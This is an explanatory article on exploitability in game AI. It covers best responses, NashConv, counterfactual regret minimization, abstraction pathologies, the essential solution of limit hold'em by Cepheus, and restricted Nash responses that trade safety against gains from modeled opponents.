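# Exploiter agents, exploitability and league training in game AI

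## Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

An agent's exploitability is the average amount that an opponent built specially to beat it could win from it. Unlike a win rate, it does not depend on which opponents the agent happened to meet. The measure comes from game theory and has been used most in computer poker. In games too large for exact calculation, researchers train a second agent, called an exploiter, whose only task is to beat the first. Exploiters also serve as training partners. In league training, the method behind DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II program AlphaStar, several kinds of agent train at once, and some train only to find the weaknesses of the others. Trained attackers have also beaten superhuman Go programs. This work raises the question of whether training against exploiters makes an agent robust in general or only fixes the weaknesses they found.

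### Policies, best responses and the value of a game

The theory is simplest in two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player ("heads-up") poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A policy, or strategy, gives the probability of each action in each situation a player can face, based only on what the player can observe. For example, a player holding a queen who cannot tell whether the opponent holds a jack or a king must use the same action probabilities in both cases. Game theorists call such a group of indistinguishable positions an information set.

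Write $u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the average payoff to player 1 when the players follow policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and $u_2 = -u_1$ for the payoff to player 2. A best response to $\pi_2$ is a policy that earns the most against it, and its payoff is

$$b_1(\pi_2) = \max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2).$$

At least one best response always involves no randomness, since a random mixture of strategies earns the average of what each would earn, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. Fixing the opponent also makes a best response easier to find, and trained exploiters rely on this. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that a frozen opponent becomes part of the environment, so the search becomes a single-agent problem that standard reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) can tackle.

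Now suppose that player 1 has to commit to a policy, and that player 2 will see it and answer with a best response. Player 1 should then choose the policy whose worst result is least bad. In a two-player zero-sum game, the amount that player 1 can secure in this way equals the amount to which player 2 can hold player 1 by the same reasoning:

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) = v_1^*.$$

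This number is the value of the game to player 1, and $v_2^* = -v_1^*$ is its value to player 2. Two policies that guarantee these values form a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only their own. An equilibrium policy earns at least the game value, on average, against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in their paper on the poker program Pluribus that a player using such a policy cannot lose in expectation if neither seat has an advantage or if the players alternate seats. They add that the players don't need to coordinate, because two equilibrium policies computed independently still form an equilibrium together.

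### The formulas

The exploitability of a single policy is what a best responder earns against it, less what that player would earn at equilibrium:

$$\varepsilon(\pi_1) = b_2(\pi_1) - v_2^*.$$

NashConv applies to a pair of policies. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = [b_1(\pi_2) - u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)] + [b_2(\pi_1) - u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)].$$

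The current payoffs $u_1$ and $u_2$ sum to zero, so they cancel, leaving $b_1(\pi_2) + b_2(\pi_1)$. The two game values also sum to zero, so this total also equals $\varepsilon(\pi_1) + \varepsilon(\pi_2)$. Computing NashConv does not require the game value, which is in general as hard to find as a solution to the game. NashConv is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

Many authors also refer to the exploitability of a pair of policies, but definitions vary. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used library of games and learning algorithms, divides NashConv by the number of players, as does *RSD-Poker* (2026). In a two-player game, this halves NashConv. If one policy fills both seats, the halved figure is that policy's own exploitability, averaged over the seats. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses "exploitability"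 for the undivided sum, which is twice as large. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a reproduction of earlier results, puts all figures on the halved scale for consistency, and anyone comparing published figures has to do the same. Poker results also use another unit, thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

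In this literature, "exploitable" means losing on average to a best responder, not accepting a set of bets that guarantees a loss, as it can mean in the philosophy of probability.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock in half the rounds, loses to scissors in a quarter and ties the rest, for an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. Always playing rock averages 0 and always playing scissors averages −0.25, so paper is the best response. The value of the game is 0, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25. If both players follow this policy, NashConv is 0.5. If one of them instead plays the equilibrium, choosing all three actions equally often, NashConv is 0.25, all of it from the other player's policy.

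### Kuhn and Leduc poker

Researchers can do this calculation exactly for two small poker games with hidden cards. Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, uses a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts in one chip and receives one card. The first player may check or bet one chip, and after a check the second player has the same choice. Whoever faces a bet must call or fold, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins. At equilibrium the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, so the value of the game is not zero and the term $v^*$ cannot be dropped from the formula.

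In equilibrium, the second player bluffs with the jack a third of the time after a check. Suppose the second player never makes this bluff but otherwise follows the equilibrium. A best-responding first player who holds the queen can then fold to every bet, because the second player bets only with the king. This raises the first player's average from −1/18 to +1/18, so the policy without the bluff has an exploitability of 1/9 of a chip per hand. A match against an equilibrium opponent would not reveal the flaw, because betting and checking with the jack earn the same against that opponent.

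Leduc hold'em is a step larger. Southey, Bowling and colleagues built it in *Bayes' Bluff* (2012) to keep the strategic elements of full hold'em at a tractable size. The deck has six cards, three ranks in two suits. Each player puts in one chip and receives a private card. After a round of betting, a shared card is dealt face up, and a second round follows with larger bets. Caen, Winands and Soemers count 936 information sets in *StratFormer* (2026), and Timbers and colleagues report that computing an exact best response takes 30 microseconds. Heads-up limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes, has about 10^14 decision points. That is barely within reach of exact methods, and the program Cepheus essentially solved the game in 2015. The no-limit version has around 10^160 decision points.

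Researchers still use Leduc as a test bed for this reason. Caen and colleagues use it to grade artificial opponents by exact exploitability, from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds per hand, before measuring how well their agent adapts to each. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes it as a standard benchmark for poker research with language models too.

### Why exploitability and win rate disagree

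A strategy with low exploitability doesn't necessarily score well against a given field of opponents, and one that scores well against them may still be highly exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, if everyone in the field always plays scissors, a player who always plays rock wins every game, though an opponent who always played paper would beat that player every time. The equilibrium strategy, which plays each move at random with equal probability, has zero exploitability but wins only a third of its games against this field on average.

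| Policy | Average per round against the field | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +1 | 1 |
| Rock 1/2, paper 1/4, scissors 1/4 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| All three equally | 0 | 0 |

The two columns rank the policies in opposite orders. Constant rock is the best response to this field, but it loses every round to anyone who switches to paper. A learner that always switched to the best response to the latest policy would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. Uniform play cannot be exploited, but it also gains nothing on average against any opponent, partly because the game is so simple. Brown and Sandholm observe that in richer games opponents make outright mistakes, and an equilibrium policy profits from them without searching for them.

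Trained agents show the same split. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) compared learning methods on Leduc poker. Neural fictitious self-play, in which an agent learns to play the average of its past best responses, was less exploitable. Policy-space response oracles, which keeps adding newly trained responses to a population, won more against a set of fixed opponents, one of which played at random. The researchers presume that agents trained to find flaws in other policies are better at recognising flaws in weak opponents, but end up somewhat further from equilibrium.

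Head-to-head results can also understate a weakness. Timbers and colleagues trained a Leduc agent with a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for 100,000 episodes and matched it against a policy very close to equilibrium. It lost 0.72 per hand over only 1,024 games. Its NashConv was 4.78, so a best responder would have won about 2.39 per hand, more than three times as much. Choosing legal actions at random gives a NashConv of 4.74, so the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than random play.

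Records against strong human players raise a similar doubt, because people learn. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top players but began to lose as their opponents gained experience. They suggest this may have happened because the training methods did not guarantee reaching an equilibrium.

Exploitability measures how badly an agent does against the opponent best able to beat it, so it ignores how hard that opponent is to find. This limitation is worst in games without hidden information. Suppose one chess program resigns on the first move and another plays superbly but loses to a single obscure line. A best responder beats both every time, so both are maximally exploitable, as Timbers and colleagues remark, although the second is clearly the better player.

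### What an imperfect exploiter can establish

The definition of exploitability contains a maximum over every policy the opponent could adopt. Any particular exploiter $e$ is just one of those policies, so

$$u_2(\pi_1, e) - v_2^* \le \varepsilon(\pi_1).$$

A trained attacker's winnings minus the game value give a lower bound on its victim's exploitability, up to the sampling error of the match. Against the rock-heavy player above, an exploiter that mixed paper and rock equally would win 0.125 per round, half of the player's true exploitability. An exploiter that had learned to always play rock would win nothing, and an observer would be wrong to conclude that the player could not be exploited.

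The bound is therefore much better at showing that an agent is exploitable than at showing that it is sound. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) used an approximate exploiter, called local best response, to show that all the leading bots it examined were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. When an attack fails, the victim may be sound or the attacker may be weak. Small games give some idea of how far the bound can fall below the true exploitability. Against random play in Leduc, a neural-network attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained reached 4.07, while the true value was 4.74.

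The same inequality limits what a successful defence proves. Suppose the rock-heavy player responds to the paper attacker by switching to a quarter rock, a quarter paper and half scissors. Constant paper now loses 0.25 per round, so a test against only the old attacker would suggest that the weakness was completely fixed. But constant rock, which used to break even, now wins 0.25 per round, so the player's exploitability is unchanged.

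### More than two players

With three or more players, playing a Nash equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player against opponents who deviate from equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who deviates can only hurt themselves, and the other player gains whatever they lose. With three players, one player's deviation can transfer winnings between the other two. This can happen even within equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker, where the known family of solutions lets the player in the second seat shift winnings between the other two without reducing its own.

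Computing equilibrium strategies independently also stops working. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far from the others as possible. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes an equilibrium separately and takes their own place in it, the players will probably not end up evenly spaced. Facebook AI wrote in its announcement of Pluribus that a player in such a game can follow an exact equilibrium strategy and still lose. NashConv can still be computed for any number of players, and zero still marks an equilibrium, but a low value no longer limits how much a player can lose when the others change their policies.

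Equilibrium play can still be useful without the guarantee. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) report that an agent playing an exact equilibrium strategy beat a variety of realistic opponents in a three-player game of hidden information.

Pluribus plays six-player no-limit hold'em. Its training method converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games but has no such guarantee with six players, so Brown and Sandholm aimed instead for consistent wins against elite professionals. In the first test, five professionals at a time, from a pool of thirteen, played 10,000 hands with one copy of the program over twelve days. Pluribus won 48 mbb/g, with a standard error of 25. In the second, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies, and Pluribus won 32 mbb/g, with a standard error of 15. The professionals in the first test had a fair chance to look for weaknesses, since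 every player kept the same alias throughout and Pluribus never adapts to its opponents. But twelve days is a short time to search, and win rates against fifteen people don't bound how much opponents trained specifically against Pluribus could win.

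## Measuring exploitability exactly in poker, 2007 to 2015

Kuhn and Leduc poker are small enough that any policy's exploitability can be computed exactly, but nobody could do this for heads-up limit hold'em until 2011. Researchers had been comparing programs since 2006 at the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where most of the leading entrants tried to approximate a Nash equilibrium. The matches determined which program won, but did not measure how close any of them was to equilibrium. From 2007 to 2015, a group centred on the University of Alberta worked out how to compute near-equilibrium policies for very large games, then how to measure their exploitability exactly, and finally produced a limit hold'em policy with almost no exploitability. Limit hold'em was the first large game with hidden information in which anyone could compute a serious program's worst case.

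### Counterfactual regret minimization

The method behind most of this progress is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Two learners play each other over many iterations, and both adjust their policies after each one. A player's regret is the amount by which the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, would have outscored the policies that the player actually used. If $\pi_1^t$ and $\pi_2^t$ are the policies in iteration $t$, player 1's average regret after $T$ iterations is

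$$R_1^T = \frac{1}{T}\max_{\pi_1'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2^t) - u_1(\pi_1^t,\pi_2^t)\right].$$

Low regret for both players implies that their average policies are close to equilibrium. Over the whole run, a fixed policy earns the same per iteration as it would against the opponent's average policy, $\bar\pi_2$. Player 1's regret is therefore $b_1(\bar\pi_2)$ minus player 1's actual average earnings, and player 2's regret is $b_2(\bar\pi_1)$ minus player 2's. One player's earnings are the other's losses, so they cancel in the sum:

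$$R_1^T + R_2^T = b_1(\bar\pi_2) + b_2(\bar\pi_1) = \text{NashConv}(\bar\pi_1,\bar\pi_2).$$

If both regrets shrink to zero, so does NashConv. The policies of individual iterations need not converge. In rock-paper-scissors, they can keep cycling while their average approaches one third for each action. In a game with several decisions, the average at each decision has to weight each iteration's action probabilities by how likely the player's own policy was to reach that decision.

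The remaining difficulty is the number of policies to compare. Bowling, Burch and colleagues report in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* that even Leduc has more than 10^86 deterministic policies. CFR avoids comparing them by keeping a separate regret for each action at each information set. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets, so a learner can reduce the regret at each information set independently.

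Regret matching does this with a simple rule: play each action with probability proportional to its accumulated positive regret, or choose at random if no action has any. Take a second player in Kuhn poker who holds the queen and faces a bet. Suppose that in this iteration the first player bets with every king and half of the jacks. Each combination of cards comes up one time in six, so the queen faces a betting jack with probability 1/12 and a betting king with probability 1/6. A call wins 2 chips from the jack and loses 2 to the king, while a fold loses the 1 chip already in the pot. Weighted by those probabilities, the two actions are worth

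$$\text{call: } \tfrac{1}{12}(2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-2) = -\tfrac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{fold: } \tfrac{1}{12}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-1) = -\tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Suppose the accumulated regret is 1/8 for each action. The player then calls half the time, which is worth −5/24. Always calling would have been worth 1/24 more and always folding 1/24 less, so the accumulated regrets become 1/6 for calling and 1/12 for folding. In the next iteration the player calls with probability 2/3. If the first player had bluffed with only a third of the jacks, calling and folding would have been worth the same and the regrets would not have changed.

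The weights 1/12 and 1/6 reflect the probabilities of the cards and the opponent's choices, but not of the player's own earlier choices. The regret is called "counterfactual" because it is computed as though the player had tried to reach this decision. If the weights included the player's own choices, a player who stopped entering some branch of the game would also stop learning how to play there.

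Zinkevich and colleagues showed that average regret under this rule falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of iterations, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many iterations. Memory use grows only in proportion to the number of information sets. This let them solve games with 10^12 states, a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle, but limit hold'em has almost 10^18 states.

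### Solving a smaller game instead

To close that gap, researchers used abstraction, merging similar situations until the game was small enough to solve and then playing the resulting policy in the real game. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands in each betting round into ten groups by their chance of winning, with a bonus for hands that later cards would make clearly strong or clearly weak. The policy had to treat all hands in a group alike, which cut the number of information sets from 3.19 × 10^14 to 5.73 × 10^7. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the policy's exploitability was 2.2 mbb/g.

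Zinkevich and colleagues pointed out that this figure holds only inside the merged game, because the opponent there has to group hands in the same way. A real opponent can tell the merged hands apart and can play in ways that the policy never had to withstand. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed that finer groupings need not steadily close this gap, although researchers had hoped they would.

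In one of their small examples, the row player chooses A or B, and the column player chooses a, b, c or d. The entries are the row player's winnings.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player's best policy is to play B with probability 8/9, which guarantees 5.33. If the column player is limited to a and b, any probability of B from 5/8 upwards is an equilibrium policy for the row player, and this range includes the full game's solution. Adding c back makes the small game more like the full one, but in its only equilibrium the row player plays B with probability 6/11. In the full game, that policy earns just 3.27 against d, while even the worst policy in the earlier range guarantees 3.75. Adding c gives the row player a reason to play A more often, and without d the column player can't exploit the change.

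Waugh and colleagues found the same effect in Leduc, using ordinary poker abstractions. They solved merged versions of the game, then computed the first player's exact exploitability in the full game. In the table, a player who distinguishes "everything" sees the full game. In the other cases, the player learns only whether the shared card pairs the private card, and the private card may also be merged. Exploitability is given in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

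| What the player distinguishes | What the training opponent distinguishes | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | 0 |
| No private ranks | Everything | 219.3 |
| King or not king | King or not king | 272.2 |
| All three private ranks | All three private ranks | 359.9 |
| Everything | All three private ranks | 491.0 |

Letting both players tell a jack from a queen raised exploitability by about a third. Even the least exploitable equilibrium of the finer game had an exploitability of 357.7, so the increase did not depend on which equilibrium the solver found. The same happened with betting abstractions. In a no-limit version of Leduc, adding a pot-sized bet to a game that had allowed only all-in bets raised exploitability from 238.0 to 373.3.

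The second and last rows are the most relevant to training against adversaries. A player who could not tell one private card from another, but trained against an unrestricted opponent, ended up less than half as exploitable as an unrestricted player who trained against a restricted opponent. Waugh and colleagues proved that letting a player make finer distinctions never makes it more exploitable if its opponent is unrestricted. But solving a game with even one unrestricted player was usually infeasible at the time, and they expected the pathologies to be common in larger poker games too.

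### The exact calculation of 2011

Testing that expectation required computing a best response in the real game. The standard method visits every state once, and limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 states, so the calculation would take ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, computed the same best response in about a day.

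Johanson and colleagues got most of their speedup by going through the events both players can see, the bets and the shared cards, and computing the values of up to 1,326 private hands at once. The standard method looks up the opponent's policy again for every hand the best responder might hold, although the opponent cannot see that hand and so acts the same way in each case. They estimate that this change made the calculation about 110 times faster. At a showdown, they sorted the hands by strength instead of comparing every possible pair, and corrected for pairs in which both players would hold the same card. This was 7.7 times faster. Treating equivalent suits as one, which is valid if the tested policy does so too, made the tree of public events 21.5 times smaller. They then split the part of the game after the first three shared cards into 24,570 independent pieces, each taking about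 four and a half minutes to compute, for a total of 76 days on one processor or just over a day on 72.

The researchers first measured trivial policies. A player who always folds loses 750 mbb/g, because it gives up a big blind in half the hands and half a big blind in the rest. Always calling is exploitable for 1,163 mbb/g and always raising for 3,698 mbb/g. They then measured seven programs from the 2010 competition. Rockhopper was the top-ranked program, and the middle column shows how the others did against it.

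| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

All seven were less exploitable than a player that always folds, but tournament rank did not predict exploitability well. The winner beat both versions of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's entry, by only a few thousandths of a big blind per hand, and it was more than twice as exploitable as either. PULPO, which gave up safety to win more from weak opponents, was the second most exploitable of the seven and won the separate event for total winnings.

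Even 135 mbb/g is more than two and a half times the 50 mbb/g that a professional aims to win. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent was unlikely to reach that figure without knowing the whole policy in advance.

The pathologies seen in Leduc were not common here. With each of four ways of grouping hands, larger merged games gave less exploitable policies. The Alberta group's programs from 2007, 2008 and 2010 also improved as the games they came from grew larger. But as CFR ran on a merged game, exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, even though exploitability in the merged game kept falling. Johanson and colleagues compared this to overfitting, in which a learner improves on its training data while getting worse on other data. They also found that giving winners 7% extra during training made the resulting policy a little less exploitable under the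 real rules. The equilibrium of the merged game was evidently not the least exploitable policy that the merged game could represent.

Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) looked for that safest policy directly in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*. Their method, CFR-BR, restricts one player to merged hands and has the opponent play a best response in the full game in every iteration. Computing a complete best response each time would have been far too slow, so they sampled one early deal of shared cards per iteration and computed the best response only for the play after it. Before that point, the opponent learned by ordinary CFR. Because the opponent is unrestricted, the learner's improvement in training carries over to the full game, and it approaches the least exploitable policy possible with its merged hands.

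*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the earlier paper of that name, reports that CFR-BR's policy was exploitable for 37 mbb/g. Hyperborean 2011, which came from the same merged game solved in the usual way, was exploitable for 106 mbb/g. Nearly two-thirds of Hyperborean's exploitability came from the choice of training opponent.

### Cepheus

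Cepheus, a program that Bowling and colleagues announced in 2015, used no abstraction. It merged only exactly equivalent situations, such as hands that differ only by a swap of suits. This left 1.38 × 10^13 information sets, three orders of magnitude more than anyone had solved before. Ordinary CFR would have needed 262 terabytes of storage and at least a thousand times more computation than the largest earlier solutions.

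Compression reduced the storage to 10.9 terabytes, and CFR+ reduced the computation. Oskari Tammelin, a hobbyist who became a co-author of the Cepheus paper, had described CFR+ in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014). He reported that it converged more than ten times faster than CFR. Its main change is to reset any negative regret total to zero after each iteration. If an action's total has fallen to −1 under CFR and then starts to gain 1/24 per iteration, the player leaves it unused for 24 more iterations, whereas CFR+ would have kept the total at zero and the player would try the action again after one. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) adds that the players update in turn and that the average policy gives later iterations more weight. In the Cepheus run, the researchers found that the latest policy was less exploitable than the average, so they discarded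 the average.

The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, which is equivalent to 900 years of work for a single core. It took 1,579 iterations of about an hour each. The researchers then used the 2011 method to measure the resulting strategy's exploitability, which was 0.986 mbb/g. The same calculation showed that the game is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g to the dealer, which proved the common belief that the dealer has the advantage.

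Researchers also used Cepheus as a near-perfect opponent for older programs, and the results show again that match losses are a poor guide to exploitability. Hyperborean 2008 was exploitable for 267 mbb/g and lost to Cepheus by 22.5 mbb/g. Its 2009 successor lost by only 18.9 but was exploitable for 441. It used a finer abstraction that its designers had solved in separate pieces, with no guarantee about the combined strategy. CFR-BR's policy lost by 9.2 and Hyperborean 2011 by 8.0, a difference within the margin of error, although Hyperborean 2011 was almost three times as exploitable.

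A fixed near-equilibrium policy won against people rather than just breaking even. Visitors to a public website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus over two years. Bowling and colleagues ranked the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands on half of their hands, then measured results on the other half so that luck in the ranking would not inflate them. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb/g on that other half.

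### What "essentially solved" means

A game is weakly solved when each player has a known policy that secures at least the value of the game from the opening position. A strong solution would also cover every later position, but Bowling and colleagues note that this idea is not well defined when information is hidden. Cepheus falls slightly short of an exact weak solution, so they call the game "essentially weakly solved". They based the cut-off on what a person could detect in a lifetime of play.

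They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and who plays a perfect best response throughout. That comes to 61.3 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, and the standard deviation of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of hands. A normally distributed average falls 1.64 standard deviations or more below its true value one time in 20. The smallest edge that the player could expect to establish with 95% confidence is therefore

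$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds per hand},$$

or about 1 mbb/g. Cepheus, at 0.986, is just under it.

This is a claim about statistical proof, and the best responder still has an edge. Over those 61.3 million hands it would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, with a standard deviation of about 39,000, and would finish ahead in roughly 94 lifetimes out of 100. The argument also covers only what one person could play. A program could play far more hands, and anyone with a copy of the policy can compute its exploitability without playing, as the researchers did.

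Within its game, though, the guarantee covers every possible opponent, including ones nobody has thought of. A strategy with this guarantee may still not win the most from weak opponents.

The guarantee also applies only to two-player games with fixed bet sizes. CFR has kept improving. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) describes a variant that beat CFR+ in every game tested, and *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) continues the work on making it faster. But no-limit hold'em is far too large for exploitability to be calculated exactly, so researchers have had to test programs for it with approximate exploiters such as local best response.

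## Equilibrium play against exploitative play in poker, from 2007

Cepheus plays the same policy against every opponent, however badly that opponent plays. Some researchers, including some who built Cepheus, have wanted programs that notice an opponent's mistakes and adjust to win more from them. An adjusted policy is no longer an equilibrium, so it can be exploited too. Since 2007, much of the work on this problem has focused on maximizing the gain for a given amount of exploitability.

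### The two cases

The case for equilibrium play is strongest against a competent opponent. A post on the Alignment Forum, *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, argues that a rational opponent who knows how the two policies fare against each other will not accept less than the game value, because the opponent could secure that value with equilibrium play. A player facing such an opponent therefore cannot expect to earn more than the game value, which equilibrium play guarantees. Equilibrium play also needs no data about the opponent, so nobody can mislead a player who uses it.

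Supporters of exploitative play answer that most opponents are not like this. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, point out that poker sessions run to hundreds or thousands of hands against the same people, while programs that approximate equilibrium treat every hand separately. In Kuhn poker, one of their test opponents bets or calls only with the king. A best responder wins 0.25 chips per hand from this player, averaged over the two seats, but an equilibrium player only breaks even. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, also note that the winners of the previous two Annual Computer Poker Competition events for total winnings had lost to some opponents but made up for it against the weakest.

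The obvious way to exploit an opponent is to model how they play and use a best response to that model. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm start from a precomputed equilibrium, adjust it towards the action frequencies they observe, and keep updating the best response during play. But a best response can lose heavily if the model is wrong or the opponent changes strategy. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) criticises equilibrium play for ignoring what past hands reveal, but acknowledges that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information.

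### A worked trade-off

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each is easy to exploit. Always playing paper wins an average of 0.25 per round against this player, but it loses every round if the opponent switches to always playing scissors.

One compromise is to play paper with probability $q$ each round and choose uniformly otherwise. This wins $0.25q$ per round on average and has an exploitability of $q$, so a player willing to accept an exploitability of 1/3 can win about 0.083. But another policy with the same exploitability wins twice as much.

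| Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Average win per round | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip (2/9, 5/9, 2/9) | 0.083 | 1/3 |
| No scissors (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 0.167 | 1/3 |
| Constant paper (0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 1 |

The coin-flip policy still plays scissors in two rounds out of nine, although scissors is the worst choice against someone who favours rock. Only constant scissors wins 1/3 per round against it, whereas constant paper and constant scissors both win 1/3 against the policy without scissors. No policy can beat 0.167 at this exploitability. If $r$, $p$ and $s$ are a policy's probabilities, it wins

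$$\tfrac{1}{4}(p - s) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(p - r) + (r - s)\right]$$

from the rock-heavy player. Constant scissors wins $p - r$ against the policy and constant paper wins $r - s$. If neither may exceed 1/3, the policy can win at most 1/6.

A policy is called $\varepsilon$-safe if its exploitability is at most $\varepsilon$. The $\varepsilon$-safe policy that earns the most against a given opponent model is an $\varepsilon$-safe best response. In 2004, Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed using such policies, but their method was too slow for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors.

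### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a way to compute these policies for poker. They change the game so that, before each hand, a hidden random draw decides how the opponent will play. With probability $p$ the opponent must follow the model, and otherwise the opponent may play freely. The player never learns the result of the draw. The player's equilibrium policy in this modified game is the restricted Nash response. If $\sigma$ is the model, it maximises

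$$p\,u_1(\pi_1, \sigma) + (1-p)\min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

Setting $p$ to 0 gives ordinary equilibrium play, and setting it to 1 gives a best response to the model. Against the rock-heavy player, uniform play remains the restricted Nash response until $p$ reaches 2/3, because the opponent can play less rock in the free rounds and make the three actions equally common overall. Between 2/3 and 8/9, the opponent has to play too much rock for this, and the response is to play rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3 of the time. Above 8/9, the response is to always play paper.

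The policy without scissors appears here because a restricted Nash response is always an $\varepsilon$-safe best response for some $\varepsilon$. Suppose a restricted Nash response has exploitability $\varepsilon$, and some other policy is no more exploitable but earns more against the model. The other policy would then score higher on the formula's first term and at least as high on its second, so its total would be higher. This contradicts the assumption that the restricted Nash response maximises the total.

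Because the modified game is still a two-player zero-sum game, Johanson and colleagues could solve it with counterfactual regret minimization in less than a day on one processor. They modeled each program by recording how often it chose each action in each merged situation, typically over five million hands of limit hold'em. They then computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to each of seven programs, choosing $p$ so that the restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 mbb/g in the merged game.

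The table covers three of the seven. PsOpti4 and S1399 were attempts at equilibrium play, while A60 was a failed experiment that a best responder could beat by more than 2,000 mbb/g. The last column averages each policy's results against the other seven programs in the tournament, including the near-equilibrium program. All figures are in mbb/g.

| Program modelled | Policy | Against that program | Against the others |
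|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | Best response | 137 | −167 |
| | Restricted Nash response | 85 | 37 |
| | Near-equilibrium | 36 | 59 |
| A60 | Best response | 2,170 | −472 |
| | Restricted Nash response | 582 | 7 |
| | Near-equilibrium | 93 | 51 |
| S1399 | Best response | 118 | −30 |
| | Restricted Nash response | 112 | 50 |
| | Near-equilibrium | 68 | 54 |

The best responses did badly against programs they were not computed to beat. Even A60 beat every best response except the one computed against it. The restricted responses, which also took account of a free opponent, gave up part of the gain and avoided most of those losses. But in all seven cases, the restricted response won less on average from the other programs than the near-equilibrium policy did.

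Responses transferred better between similar programs. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and merged game, and differed only in how long the method had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 mbb/g from S1239, about 30% less than the 106 that S1239's own best response won. The two restricted responses won 105 and 111. Johanson and colleagues explain that the restricted-response method makes a policy concentrate on general weaknesses, because exploiting details specific to one program is not worth the added risk.

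They also tested an adaptive player that chose among four counter-policies during a match, mostly using whichever had done best so far. When the counter-policies were restricted responses, it won more than the near-equilibrium program against BluffBot and Monash, two independently developed programs it had not prepared for. It did poorly against both when the counter-policies were best responses. This is better evidence of generalisation than the individual results, but it comes from only two unseen opponents.

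### Trusting the model only where there is data

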